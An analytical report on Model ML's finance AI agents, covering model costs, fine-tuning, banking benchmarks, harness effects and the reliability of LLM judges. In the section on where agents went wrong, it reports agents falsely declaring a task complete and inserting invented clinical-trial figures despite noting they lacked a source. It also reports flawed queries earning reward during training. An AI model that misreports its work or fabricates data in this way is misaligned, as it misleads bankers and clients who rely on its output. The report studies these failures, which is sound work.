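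Public prices roughly support Model ML's cost figures. Sol used 1.1 million tokens per deck and Fable 5 used 1.4 million. If Fable 5 cost the same as its successor, Fable 5.1 ($10 for input and $50 for output), Sol's decks would cost about 31% as much as Fable 5's, close to the reported third. For spreadsheets, based on the token counts and the Opus 5 prices in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Terra would cost 17% to 21% as much as Opus 5, a little below the reported quarter.

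Token prices alone don't explain the 2% figure for single filings. Terra's tokens cost between a fifth and a quarter as much as Fable's, on the same assumption about Fable 5's price, so Terra must also have used about a tenth as many tokens or had far more of them cached.

The table also suggests that most of the saving comes from choosing the right size of model, and less from having many suppliers. A bank that used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models would have had the best score, a close second or the recommended cheap option in five of the six rows. Model ML recommended another supplier's model only for searching many documents.

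Having several suppliers protects a bank if one of them fails. For example, Anthropic's page for the Fable models includes a notice that Fable 5 had become unavailable, followed by another that it was back.

### What has changed since August

Nearly every leading model in the August results now has a successor. Anthropic has released Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and Google has Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Forkast. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, the day Model ML announced its Series B.

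GPT-6.2 Sol may already have changed the best choice for several kinds of work. It costs $2 per million tokens for new input, the same as GPT-5.6 Terra, and less than Terra for output and cached input. OpenAI says it came within half a point of the much more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test. If it is also better than Terra at finance and uses no more tokens, Terra is no longer on the frontier, and three of the cheap options in the table are out of date.

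Model ML says the results have "a shelf life" and that it reruns the Composite as new models appear and prices change. This is useful for a bank without a team to do the testing. The savings may go to the bank or to Model ML, depending on the contract's pricing.

### The company's own models

An open-weight model is already trained when it is released, and fine-tuning trains it further on examples of a particular kind of work. In the simplest version, each example pairs an input, such as a page from a filing, with the right output, such as the company's total debt. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the right output more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

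OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is one reason to start with an open-weight model. Another is cost, because a model that only has to find debt figures can be much smaller than one that can also write software or discuss history, and a smaller model needs less computing power for each token.

According to General Atlantic's press release, Model ML's own models cost 2% as much to run as frontier models on the workloads they handle, are five times faster in most cases, and are at least as accurate.

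The price is believable because anyone can buy GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model, for $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, or about 2% of what Fable 5.1 cost. Matching a frontier model's accuracy at that price would be impressive, but Luna's slide decks in the Composite were visibly worse than a frontier model's.

The 2% figure also depends on which frontier model Model ML uses for comparison, and when. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, eleven weeks after the older model came out. If frontier costs fell by two-thirds on Model ML's tasks and its own costs stayed the same, 2% would become 6%.

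The saving on the whole bill depends on *s*, the share of former frontier-model spending that moves to Model ML's own models. The cost of the work that moves falls by 98%, so the total bill falls to 1 − 0.98*s* of its former size. That is 90% if a tenth of the spending moves, 51% if half moves, and 12% if nine-tenths moves. Model ML says the share is growing but hasn't disclosed it.

A large share of the tasks could still be a small share of the spending. Suppose a bank runs 80 simple lookups at $0.05 each and 20 analyses at $2 each, for a total of $44. If Model ML's own models take over all the lookups at 2% of the cost, they do 80% of the tasks, but the bill falls by only 9%, to about $40. Lookups are probably the easiest tasks to move, and the Composite suggests the costly analyses still need a frontier model.

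The comparison with frontier models may also exaggerate what the fine-tuned models add to routing. A router based on the August results might already have sent single-filing questions to Terra at 2% of Fable 5's cost. Replacing Terra with a fine-tuned model at the same cost would save no money, although the fine-tuned model might be faster or more accurate.

### Results from other fine-tuned models

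The best-known test in finance comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, a startup that sells a service for training AI models. They wanted to automate some of the sorting that investors do before they start reading. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks, including deciding whether an article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins.

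Frontier models were right only about half the time with a simple prompt. Instructions written by experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 84.7%. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and passed the 80% that Bridgewater's investors wanted before they would rely on such a system. Each task cost 13.8 times less than with the frontier model.

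Bridgewater's researchers followed this in August 2026 with a project closer to Model ML's work. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 to turn questions into database queries, which Model ML's agent also has to write. Their model was more accurate than Fable 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost 12–15% as much.

In a similar result, a version of Kimi fine-tuned for legal work matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost, according to a Financial Times article summarised in *Small but mighty* (2026), by the law firm CMS.

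All three results support the idea that a fine-tuned model can be cheaper than a frontier model and at least as good on a narrow task. But their costs were 7% to 15% of a frontier model's, well above Model ML's 2%. Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues came closer in *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, where their best results, on tasks such as extracting data and using tools, were costs up to 30 times lower (about 3%) and answers up to four times faster. Bridgewater's researchers started with very large open-weight models, so Model ML could plausibly reach 2% by using smaller ones for easier jobs.

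None of this evidence is fully independent. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that Bridgewater and Thinking Machines ran the evaluation themselves and both have a commercial interest in the result. According to ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment* (2026), the 13.8-fold saving leaves out the experts' time and the cost of training.

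Model ML has the same costs, but unlike a bank that trains its own model, it can spread them over many clients. Running the models inside a client's own systems could offset some of the saving, because the client may need dedicated machines that cost money even when idle.

### Where the examples come from

Model ML says it never uses customer data to train AI models. That should reassure banks, but it rules out training on real deal documents and bankers' corrections to the agent's work, which might be the best training material.

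Model ML could also get examples from the millions of public company documents it gained by buying Captide, and from the former finance professionals it employs, who can write tasks and mark the answers. It would have to keep those tasks separate from the ones in the Composite, or the benchmark would only show that its models had seen the questions before. A larger AI model can also produce examples. Jesson and colleagues trained small models on a large model's best outputs, which they selected with software. The UChicago Data Science Clinic's *AI on a Budget*, by a student team working with the investment research firm Morningstar, describes a way to generate artificial examples from a small number of real ones.

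These sources are probably good enough for finding a figure in a filing, where anyone with the document can check the answer, but they may not be enough for tasks that need judgement. Bridgewater first bought labels from outside vendors whose staff weren't investors, and the model trained on them did poorly because many of the labels were wrong. The researchers then had the model answer its own training questions and sent the investors only the examples where its answer differed from the label. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own account, attributes the success to "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text".

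Even questions with definite answers need careful preparation. Zhu and colleagues checked 2,500 examples from a widely used set of database questions and found mistakes in more than half of the reference answers. An AI model they used to check the answers caught only about a quarter of the errors human experts flagged.

They also found that a bad method can earn a reward if its result is correct. One query averaged the prices of individual items instead of order totals. It got the right number because every order in that database contained a single item. In a pilot run, about a third of the queries that earned a reward had this kind of flaw. This could also happen in finance if a model used last year's EBITDA instead of the last twelve months' and the two figures were equal in the training example.

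So Model ML's promise probably limits which jobs its own models can take over. The company can hire former bankers to teach a model how bankers generally choose comparable companies, but teaching it how a particular client chooses them would be much harder. For that, the agent has to rely on the written skills and templates that each client sets up.

### Whether newer general models will catch up

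CMS notes that models fine-tuned for a whole field, such as law or finance, have often fallen behind the next generation of general models. Hebbia, which sells document-analysis AI to financial firms, took the same view of its own work. Sacra's *Fine-tuning optional for document workflows* quotes an interview about Hebbia in which fine-tuning is called "a waste of compute". Each new general model improved the product more than further training could, so Hebbia concentrated on getting new open-weight models into use quickly.

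On Bridgewater's tasks, however, GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate, which suggests that general progress wasn't helping much with this kind of judgement. But ZenML notes that the frontier models in that comparison came out within a few months of one another. GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 have been released since. CMS suggests that a firm's private knowledge could give it a more lasting advantage, because general models can't learn it from public sources. Model ML has promised not to train on client data, which makes that advantage harder for it to build.

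The objection is weaker for narrow tasks that an agent repeats thousands of times, an exception Sacra also makes. A new frontier model that scores two points higher on such a task but costs fifty times as much isn't much of a threat to Model ML's own models. Model ML can also reuse its training examples on the next good open-weight model, so the examples may be worth more than any one model it trains on them.

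Cheap general models are a more serious threat. OpenAI's rate card lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, which is 1% of the price of GPT-6 Astra and at most half the price of GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI offers it only in its own products ChatGPT Work and Codex. If OpenAI starts selling a model like it to developers, Model ML will have to show that its own models are more accurate or faster, because a low price alone won't set them apart.

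## How good the finished work is

When Model ML announced its Series A in November 2025, it also described a contest in which its checking software and consultants from McKinsey and Bain looked for errors in real Word and PowerPoint documents. According to Model ML (2025), the software caught more errors and took under three minutes, while the consultants took over an hour.

Model ML didn't say how many consultants took part, how many documents they checked, or who decided what counted as an error. It also didn't break the errors down by type, which matters because a bank would care far more about one outdated debt figure than about forty misspelt words.

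The number of false alarms is also missing, and "more accurate" depends on it. Suppose a deck contains 20 errors. The consultants find 12 and flag nothing else. The software finds 15 but also flags 45 correct items. Somebody then has to check 60 flags, which at a minute each takes as long as the consultants did.

Still, the result is plausible. People get tired when they compare numbers across a hundred slides, and AI models are now very good at a simple version of this job. *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, describes a test of 1,960 claims made by editing company filings. A model had to decide whether an excerpt supported each claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. Language models got between 99.2% and 100% right. Checking a real deck is harder because the software first has to find the right passage. And a tool that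 is good at finding errors in decks isn't necessarily good at making them.

### Decks and workbooks in Model ML's own tests

The only published scores for files made by Model ML's agent come from the Composite, Model ML's own benchmark. OpenAI published them in August 2026 in a customer story about GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
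| Attempts that produced a deck | 100% | 76% | 82% | 74% |
| Decks ready for review | 43.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Key workbook figures correct | 83.3% | 82.8% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| Workbooks with every key figure correct | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model ML calls the second measure professional readiness. A deck passes if it is ready for "substantive review", meaning a colleague can start on the content instead of sending the file back. Englander says the numbers should trace to their sources and the slides should be editable. This standard is lower than client-ready, since a deck can meet it and still make a poor case for the deal. Even so, more than half of the best model's decks didn't pass.

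Sol's 16.6-point lead over Opus 5 on this measure is one of the headline figures on OpenAI's page. About half of that lead is probably due to Opus 5 failing to produce a PowerPoint file in 24% of cases. If each of those counted as a failure, about 35% of the decks it did produce were ready for review, which would cut the gap to roughly eight points. A missing deck is annoying, but the harness could try again, and there is no risk of sending a client a flawed deck by mistake. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher than Sol for layout and chart legibility.

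Model ML checked workbooks by comparing the key figures in each with those in a reference workbook. Sol got 83.3% of these figures right, about the same as Opus 5. But only half of Sol's workbooks had every key figure right, compared with 60% for Opus 5, Fable 5 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. This comparison appears only in a table further down OpenAI's customer story.

The ten-point gap may not mean much. All the percentages for fully correct workbooks would fit a test of 30 files, in which case Sol was three workbooks behind. Likewise, Sol's half-point lead on key figures could be a single number out of 180. A more useful finding for a bank is that every model tested got at least one of the main numbers wrong in at least 40% of its workbooks.

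### An independent test built by bankers

The most detailed outside source on this kind of work is *BankerToolBench*, a test from April 2026 (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026). It gave AI agents 100 assignments of the sort that junior investment bankers receive and graded the spreadsheets, decks and reports they produced. It found that the agents were poor at keeping files consistent with one another.

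The researchers consulted 502 current and former bankers. Of these, 322 answered surveys about which work is routine and where AI would help, eight senior bankers gave hour-long interviews, and 172 spent more than 5,700 hours in total building the test. Most of the 172 had worked at large or elite banks such as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Lazard, and all had at least two years' experience.

Each assignment copies a job that its author once did. More than a third involve building a financial model or comparing scenarios, and 15 are leveraged buyouts or credit analyses. Human bankers took an average of five hours to complete one, and up to 21. At least four bankers worked on every assignment, and either of the two final reviewers could send it back.

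The agent receives a request much like one a senior banker would give a junior, with a little more guidance on conventions. It also receives a data room and tools for looking up market data, company filings and logos. It can't use the internet, and it sees only information that was available on the date of the original job. One assignment can take more than 500 calls to the AI model.

Bankers then wrote a rubric for each assignment, with 150 criteria on average. They needed that many because different bankers, looking at the same file, pointed out quite different flaws. The criteria cover technical correctness, presentation, instructions, consistency, the disclosure of risks, and whether a reader can see where the numbers came from. Each has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical), and the agent either passes or fails it. The score is the weight of the criteria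 it passes as a percentage of the total:

score = 100 × (sum of weights passed) / (sum of all weights)

An AI agent does the grading, so that anyone can repeat the test.

### What the bankers thought of the results

GPT-5.4 came first among nine AI models, with a score of about 58. OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 scored 56 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 53, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were around 30. Agents did best at preparing marketing material for clients and worst at jobs with long chains of exact calculations. The average score on financial models of mergers was 35.

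A score of 58 is hard to interpret, so the researchers also asked 21 bankers to rate files made by the two leading labs' best models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The bankers rated how close each file was to something they would send to their boss, and none of the 172 ratings was "sendable as-is". The researchers describe this as 0% client-ready, but the question was about showing the work to a vice president or managing director, who would normally expect to make corrections.

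A cut-off score of 80 best predicted whether a banker thought a file needed only light edits or none. Files above it were 3.35 times as likely to get that verdict as files below it. GPT-5.4 reached 80 on 16% of assignments, and on 13% it did so in all three attempts. Only 2% of its files passed every critical criterion.

More than half of the bankers said they would use the AI's work as a starting point rather than begin again, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. How much time that saves depends on how quickly they can tell a good draft from a bad one and on how many drafts are usable. Suppose a job takes five hours by hand, checking a draft takes one hour, and repairing a usable draft takes two more. If half the drafts are usable, a banker spends three hours on half the jobs and six on the rest, where the hour of checking was wasted.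 The average is four and a half hours, a saving of 10%. If nine drafts in ten are usable, the average falls to 3.3 hours.

Handshake AI, the company behind the test, supplies AI labs with professionals who help train and evaluate their models. It therefore benefits if AI models need more teaching from bankers. But the researchers published the assignments, rubrics and grading software, so others can check the result.

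The test also differs from work at a real bank in ways that could raise or lower the agents' scores. The data is cleaner than in a live deal, and the agent doesn't have to handle conflicting requests from colleagues. But it can't use the bank's templates or earlier deals, and it gets no feedback before it hands in the work. When the researchers added notes on banking conventions and the expected format to the requests, scores rose significantly. Model ML's skills and templates hold the same kind of information, so an agent that a bank has set up well should do better than one without them.

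### How a deck can score 96 and be unusable

Lau and colleagues warn that even a file that scores above 95 may not be client-ready. Suppose an adviser prepares a deck on the company from the earlier leveraged buyout example, and graders check it against 100 criteria. The deck passes 95. Four of the failures are trivial, such as a missing page number, but the fifth is a valuation of $1,100 million when the analysis supports $1,000 million.

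If the private equity firm paid the higher price and put in the extra $100 million itself, its annual return would fall from 17.6% to 12.5%, below its 15% minimum. The deck is worse than useless because its performance on the other 95 criteria makes it look trustworthy.

Weighting the criteria doesn't solve this. Suppose 10 of the 100 criteria are critical, 30 major, 40 minor and 20 nice to have, for a total weight of 390. The deck loses 10 points for the wrong valuation and 1 for each of the four trivial failures, so it scores 376 out of 390, or about 96%. The valuation error takes away less than 3% of the marks, even though the valuation is one of the most important items in the rubric.

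An average over many decks is even more misleading. An agent that makes ten decks like this one averages 96, but the bank can't use any of them. An agent that makes five perfect decks and five that score 60 averages only 80, but the bank can use the five perfect ones after someone checks all ten to identify them.

The chance that a file has no serious mistakes also falls quickly as the number of critical items rises. If a deck has 20 critical items and the agent gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is that probability raised to the power of 20.

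| Chance of getting each item right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 82% | 2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Mistakes tend to cluster, because one bad input spoils several results, so the share of fully correct files is usually higher than it would be if mistakes were independent. Judging by the percentages, Model ML's workbooks had about six key figures each. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that got 83% of those figures right would produce a fully correct workbook only a third of the time, but Sol did so half the time.

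The table also gives a reason for optimism. An improvement from 95% to 99% on each item would look small on most leaderboards, but it would more than double the number of usable decks.

### Where the agents went wrong

Lau and colleagues used an AI model to find the first clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed attempts, then sorted the mistakes by type. Faulty code or formulas accounted for 41%, and errors of reasoning for 27%. In another 18%, the agent stopped looking for data too early, and in 13% it made something up.

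The failure most familiar to bankers is two numbers that should match but don't. In one pitch deck, a summary slide gave a company's revenue over the last twelve months as $189.5 billion, while the table on the next slide gave $201.0 billion for 2025. The agent may have mixed up the two periods. This can easily happen when an agent writes separate programs to build separate files or slides, each with its own copy of the numbers.

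The agents had more trouble with technical correctness than with consistency. Weighted by importance, GPT-5.4 passed 57% of the checks on technical correctness and 66% of those on consistency. But failing about a third of the consistency checks still means a lot of contradictions for a document meant to win a client's trust. AutoCheck should catch the revenue mismatch.

It would have more trouble with a mistake that appears in every file. In one merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses. In others, agents valued loss-making companies as a multiple of their earnings, which makes no sense when earnings are negative.

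Some of the code failures produced spreadsheets that looked finished but didn't work. One assignment asked for a model of the software company Datadog buying its smaller rival PagerDuty with cash, shares or a mix of both. The agent did all the calculations in a separate program and pasted only the results into Excel, so changing the purchase price would have changed nothing else in the file. The program contained a function for writing formulas, but the agent never used it. The file scored 22 out of 100. Opus 4.6 and its predecessor often did the same thing and lost many points for it, because bankers consider it unacceptable. Model ML's agent is supposed to build live formulas, and its tests check that a workbook recalculates.

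The agents were also oddly bad at dealing with obstacles. For a sheet comparing company bonds, GPT-5.4 requested five filings and got one. The error message named a tool that would list the available filings, but the agent repeated the failed requests, got the same errors, and declared the job complete with one filing.

Made-up data was the least common failure but probably the most dangerous, because an invented figure is harder to spot than a broken formula, which shows up as soon as somebody tests it. One assignment was to make a table of competing drugs with a source for every figure. For one drug, the agent wrote in its log that it needed a firmer source than memory. It searched the filings, found none, and put precise clinical trial results in the deck anyway. Model ML's clickable footnotes should help if every figure has one.

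### Newer models and other tests

All nine models in that test are now old. The only later BankerToolBench score is MiniMax M3's 76%, listed on LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench*, a page that tracks published results. That is well above GPT-5.4's 58%, which is surprising because MiniMax M3 came only 58th out of 77 in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, a test of building financial models. LLM Stats doesn't say which harness or grader was used, and either could explain some of the difference. Even if the score is accurate, it is below the cut-off of 80 that best predicted a banker's approval.

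Mercor, which also sells evaluations by finance professionals, runs a test called APEX-Agents with 160 investment banking tasks. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* ranks Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash first as of September 2026. It completed 71.3% of the tasks correctly on the first attempt and scored 77.1% when partly correct answers earned some credit. Opus 5.5 came second, with 69.3% and 73.7%.

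These tasks are much smaller than the ones behind the 2% and 16% scores, so the difference isn't a good measure of progress. In Mercor's example, the agent gets a finished merger model, changes two assumptions and reports eight percentages, each of which must be correct to two decimal places. According to Lau and colleagues, the banking tasks in APEX-Agents take a person about 1.4 hours on average, only 17% of them ask for a file, and graders typically check fewer than three things. That also explains why each model's two scores are so close, since an answer with so few criteria has little room to be mostly right and still fail, as a deck with 150 criteria can. Mercor itself says that agents can edit financial models but can't yet reliably build complex ones from scratch.

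In Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark, agents search filings and do calculations to write answers to questions about public companies. They aren't asked to produce spreadsheets or decks. One question is whether a health insurer came closer to owing its customers a rebate in 2025 or in 2020. Fable 5.2 leads the current version, 2.1, with 69.5%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6%.

The scoring handles the problem of the wrong valuation better than a simple average would. Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which describes version 2, explains that some facts in each question are "dealbreakers". An answer that gets one of them wrong scores zero, while other mistakes lose only some of the marks. Under a stricter rule that requires every detail to be right, the best model on version 2 passed little more than half the questions. Scores also varied by topic, with a best score of 85% for analysing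 company results but only 35% for financial modelling.

Even scores from two versions of the same test aren't comparable. Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% on version 2 and 67.9% on version 2.1, after Vals AI revised the questions and changed the AI models that grade the answers. Opus 4.7 led the earlier version 1.1 with 64.4%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, but scored 51.5% on version 2. Putting these scores on one chart would make AI models appear to get worse at finance in the spring of 2026 and better in the autumn, when only the test had changed.

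The Excel Modeling Benchmark is closer to Model ML's work. It tests agents on building complete financial models that would take an expert at least five hours. In half of the test, the agent fills in a template, and the grader compares each cell with the right answer. In the other half, the agent starts from an empty workbook and can earn partial credit. Fable 5.2 leads the current version with 77.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 76.0%.

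In results from the previous version, the leading models passed about 89% of the checks on formulas but only about 64% of the checks on numbers when they started from an empty workbook. The gap arises because an error in one number spreads to others. In the buyout example, an agent could link every formula correctly and still enter $450 million of remaining debt instead of $400 million. The formula for the return would pass because it points at the right cells, but the return and every figure that depends on it would be wrong. For the same reason, Fable 5.1 scored 87 for summarising a data room, where an error usually stays in one place, but only 70 for leveraged buyouts.

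The lowest scores come from tests with long, loosely described assignments. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes one for finance, covering areas such as corporate finance, banking and investing. GPT-6 Astra scores 37.3% on it, and Opus 5.5 leads with 42.5%, a fast improvement on Opus 5's 23.8%. Surge AI's similar test for tax work counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the rubric, and the best model passes 10.8% of the time.

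| Test | What the agent has to do | Leading score | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | Long assignments, often with several files | GPT-5.4, 58% (April) | Weighted share of criteria passed |
| APEX-Agents, banking | Shorter tasks, usually with a few exact answers | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 71% (September) | Tasks entirely right at the first attempt |
| Finance Agent v2.1 | Written answers about company filings | Fable 5.2, 69% | Partial credit, or zero for a wrong key fact |
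| Excel Modeling Benchmark v1.1 | A complete financial model | Fable 5.2, 77% | Exact matches in templates, partial credit elsewhere |

The results in the third column aren't comparable across tests, so they don't show that agents are better at building financial models than at answering questions about filings. The tests differ in difficulty, in how they grade partly correct answers, and in which models their makers had tried by the time of the ranking. APEX and APEX-Agents, both Mercor banking tests, also produce different rankings despite their similar names. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* ranks GPT-5.6 Terra second on APEX, but no OpenAI model is in the top ten for APEX-Agents.

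Other benchmarks also rank the models differently from Model ML's Composite. In the Composite, GPT-5.6 Sol produced far more decks ready for review than Opus 5 did. On Surge AI's finance assignments, Opus 5 scored 23.8% and Sol scored 11.8%, and on the Excel Modeling Benchmark the two scored almost the same. All of these results could be right, since the tasks and harnesses differ.

### No outside score for Model ML

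None of these rankings includes Model ML's product. Lau and colleagues tested AI models in general-purpose harnesses that anyone can download. Mercor, Vals AI and Surge AI rank AI models too, giving each the same basic tools. The scores measure the kind of model that Model ML buys from its suppliers, and the agent it sells to banks could do better or worse.

The independent results suggest that newer AI models should be considerably better than GPT-5.4 was in April, particularly at finding facts and writing formulas, and that it is realistic to expect a good draft from Model ML. But on assignments that take a person several hours, even the leading models get important numbers wrong often enough that somebody has to check the whole file.

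Model ML could settle much of the uncertainty by running its agent on BankerToolBench, which accepts any harness. The researchers have kept some assignments private, so they could also test whether a good score came from practising on the public ones. They put the cost of grading at about 50 cents per assignment, or around $50 for all 100.

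## What the harness adds, and how far automated grades can be trusted

Any competitor can buy the frontier models that Model ML uses, so the company's case rests largely on its harness. In August 2026 Stanciuc said Model ML's "central bet" is that the AI model is no longer what matters most.

Testing the bet would mean running one AI model with and without Model ML's harness, then comparing the gain with the gain from using a better model. The closest evidence comes from *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), in which Gibert, Despujols and Rochet studied a different system for bank presentations while developing it.

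### A small model in a strict harness

The system runs on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to host on their own server. Ordinary software does as much of the work as it can. It starts by building a registry of the figures that the deck may use. Each entry holds a value, its unit, the period it covers, the kind of source it came from and, if the software calculated the value, the formula. If only the bank would know a figure, the software records a named gap.

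In the earlier buyout example, one registry entry would be the debt at sale, which is $400 million in year five, calculated from the repayment schedule. Templates set the list of pages and supply some of the wording. The AI model provides the recommendation and, on some pages, chooses, orders or writes the sentences. Sentences contain the names of registry entries in place of numbers, and the software fills in the values.

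The software then rejects any text with a number that didn't come from the registry. A sentence with "about $400 million" typed into it would fail, even though the figure is right. Another check looks for contradictions, such as a title that describes debt as falling when the registry shows it rising.

This design should prevent the stale $450 million slide, because every page takes the figure from the same entry. It might not catch the missing $100 million loan, because the checks cover only what is in the registry.

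### What the harness was worth

The researchers tested the system on 17 documents about real companies, including credit reviews, financing pitches and advice on acquisitions, using public information. Over eight rounds, coding agents changed the templates, software and prompts, mostly to fix defects that an AI judge had pointed out in the previous round.

Eight LLM judges from six model families then graded decks out of 100 without knowing who or what had made them. Consistency and auditability carried the most weight, at 20 points, while visual quality carried only 5. For comparison, Qwen and Anthropic's Opus also wrote all 17 documents without a harness, from a short prompt and the collected financial data.

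Seven of the judges graded all three versions. The table's last column shows the difference between Opus and Qwen when neither used the harness, calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Score for Qwen with harness | Points gained by adding the harness | Points gained by using Opus instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.9 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
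| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.1 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.4 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.5 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 87.8 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 79.8 | 8.5 | 4.3 |

The harness raised scores by 8.5 to 16.9 points, and each judge preferred the harness version for at least 15 of the 17 documents. Among the content criteria, the largest gain was in consistency and auditability, which the registry is meant to improve.

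The researchers gave Qwen a longer prompt that included the rubric, the conventions of bank presentations and an instruction to check its own work. Decks made with the harness still scored 10.6 to 20.4 points higher.

Replacing Qwen with Opus did close it. Qwen with the harness scored between 2.1 points below and 4.3 points above Opus with the short prompt, so adding the harness raised scores about as much as switching to a far more capable AI model. Opus was the only judge that preferred the decks Opus had written. AI models are known to favour their own writing, but the researchers couldn't establish that this was the reason.

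That is good news for a bank that wants to keep everything on its own machines, but it doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model. The researchers also never tested Opus inside the harness, although Model ML mostly sells a frontier model in a specialised harness. Opus might have gained much less than Qwen did, because it already avoided many of the mistakes that the harness prevents.

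Some of the harness's lead came from its slide design, since the direct versions used a plain layout. The researchers therefore removed page numbers, section codes and other traces of the templates, and five judges graded the text alone, out of 95. All five scored the harness text higher than Qwen's direct text for all 17 documents, by an average of 20.4 to 33.6 points. Against Opus, the harness text ranged from 4.7 points behind to 0.8 ahead.

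These gaps may be overstated. The judges saw the versions side by side, which can exaggerate differences. LLM judges also sometimes reward length, and the harness text had a median of about 5,000 words, against 2,100 for Qwen alone.

A more serious problem is that the system was graded on the same 17 documents its developers had used to improve it. The table shows its seventh round, after the developers had repaired its decks six times, while the direct versions were first attempts. The system's lead might well have been smaller on new documents.

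The final decks also contain long passages of template text, and the surviving records don't show how much of the rest Qwen wrote. A bank may not care whether a good paragraph came from a template, but an unusual deal would need new templates. No bankers graded the decks, so the scores measure only what AI judges prefer.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) gives another reason to test a tuned harness on new material. On questions that required combining several facts, a tuned harness let an 8-billion-parameter model outscore a 32-billion-parameter model in its original harness. But the tuning also made the smaller model worse at the harder problems.

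### Changing the harness around a stronger model

On BankerToolBench, the test built by bankers, Lau and colleagues ran two stronger AI models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in three general-purpose harnesses called OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose. Across the harnesses, Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. Changing the AI model within a single harness made a far bigger difference, with scores from around 30 to 58.

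The harness had more effect on cost. GPT-5.2 cost an average of $2.32 per run in OpenHands and $1.10 in OpenCode, which also produced slightly better work. In one run, Goose spent 50 minutes on more than 130 tool calls, including repeated searches for companies whose shares no longer traded.

This is weak evidence against Model ML because none of the three harnesses was made for finance. They differ mainly in how they run the loop. The banking notes raised scores in the same benchmark, which suggests that a harness's contents may matter more than how it runs the loop.

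Tests outside finance have found larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding test on which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. *How good is your harness?* found that, on a test of command-line tasks, choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best AI model.

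*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1, depending on the harness. Within any one harness, it beat the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna by only 2.0 to 5.3 points, so a poor choice of harness could waste the money spent on the better model. But Sol's scores with six of the harnesses differed by at most 3.3 points, so the one weak harness accounted for about half of its range.

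The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the AI models in that test, and 39.2 points for a Qwen model. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), weaker models in Harness-Bench generally depended more on the harness. This would explain why the presentation system helped a small Qwen model so much, while Opus 4.6 did equally well in all three harnesses that Lau and colleagues tried.

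If the pattern holds in banking, Model ML's harness should help most with the cheap open-weight models to which the company is moving more of its work. It should add less to frontier models, and less still as they improve. The company's "central bet" may therefore be right for finding figures in filings but wrong for the hardest analysis, for which it found no adequate cheap model in its own tests.

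*When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of AI models on the same test. The Composite's rankings may therefore not hold outside Model ML's own harness.

### The same decks with different scores

Most of these results for bank documents rely on LLM judges, and Gibert and colleagues found that the choice of judge could affect a score more than the choice of deck. The same 17 harness decks averaged 75.5 when Sonnet graded them and 93.4 when Qwen did. Qwen, GLM and Gemini approved nine or ten of the decks to be sent to a client unchanged, while Opus, Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna Pro approved none. Differences between judges accounted for 59% of the variation in these scores, and differences between decks for 14%.

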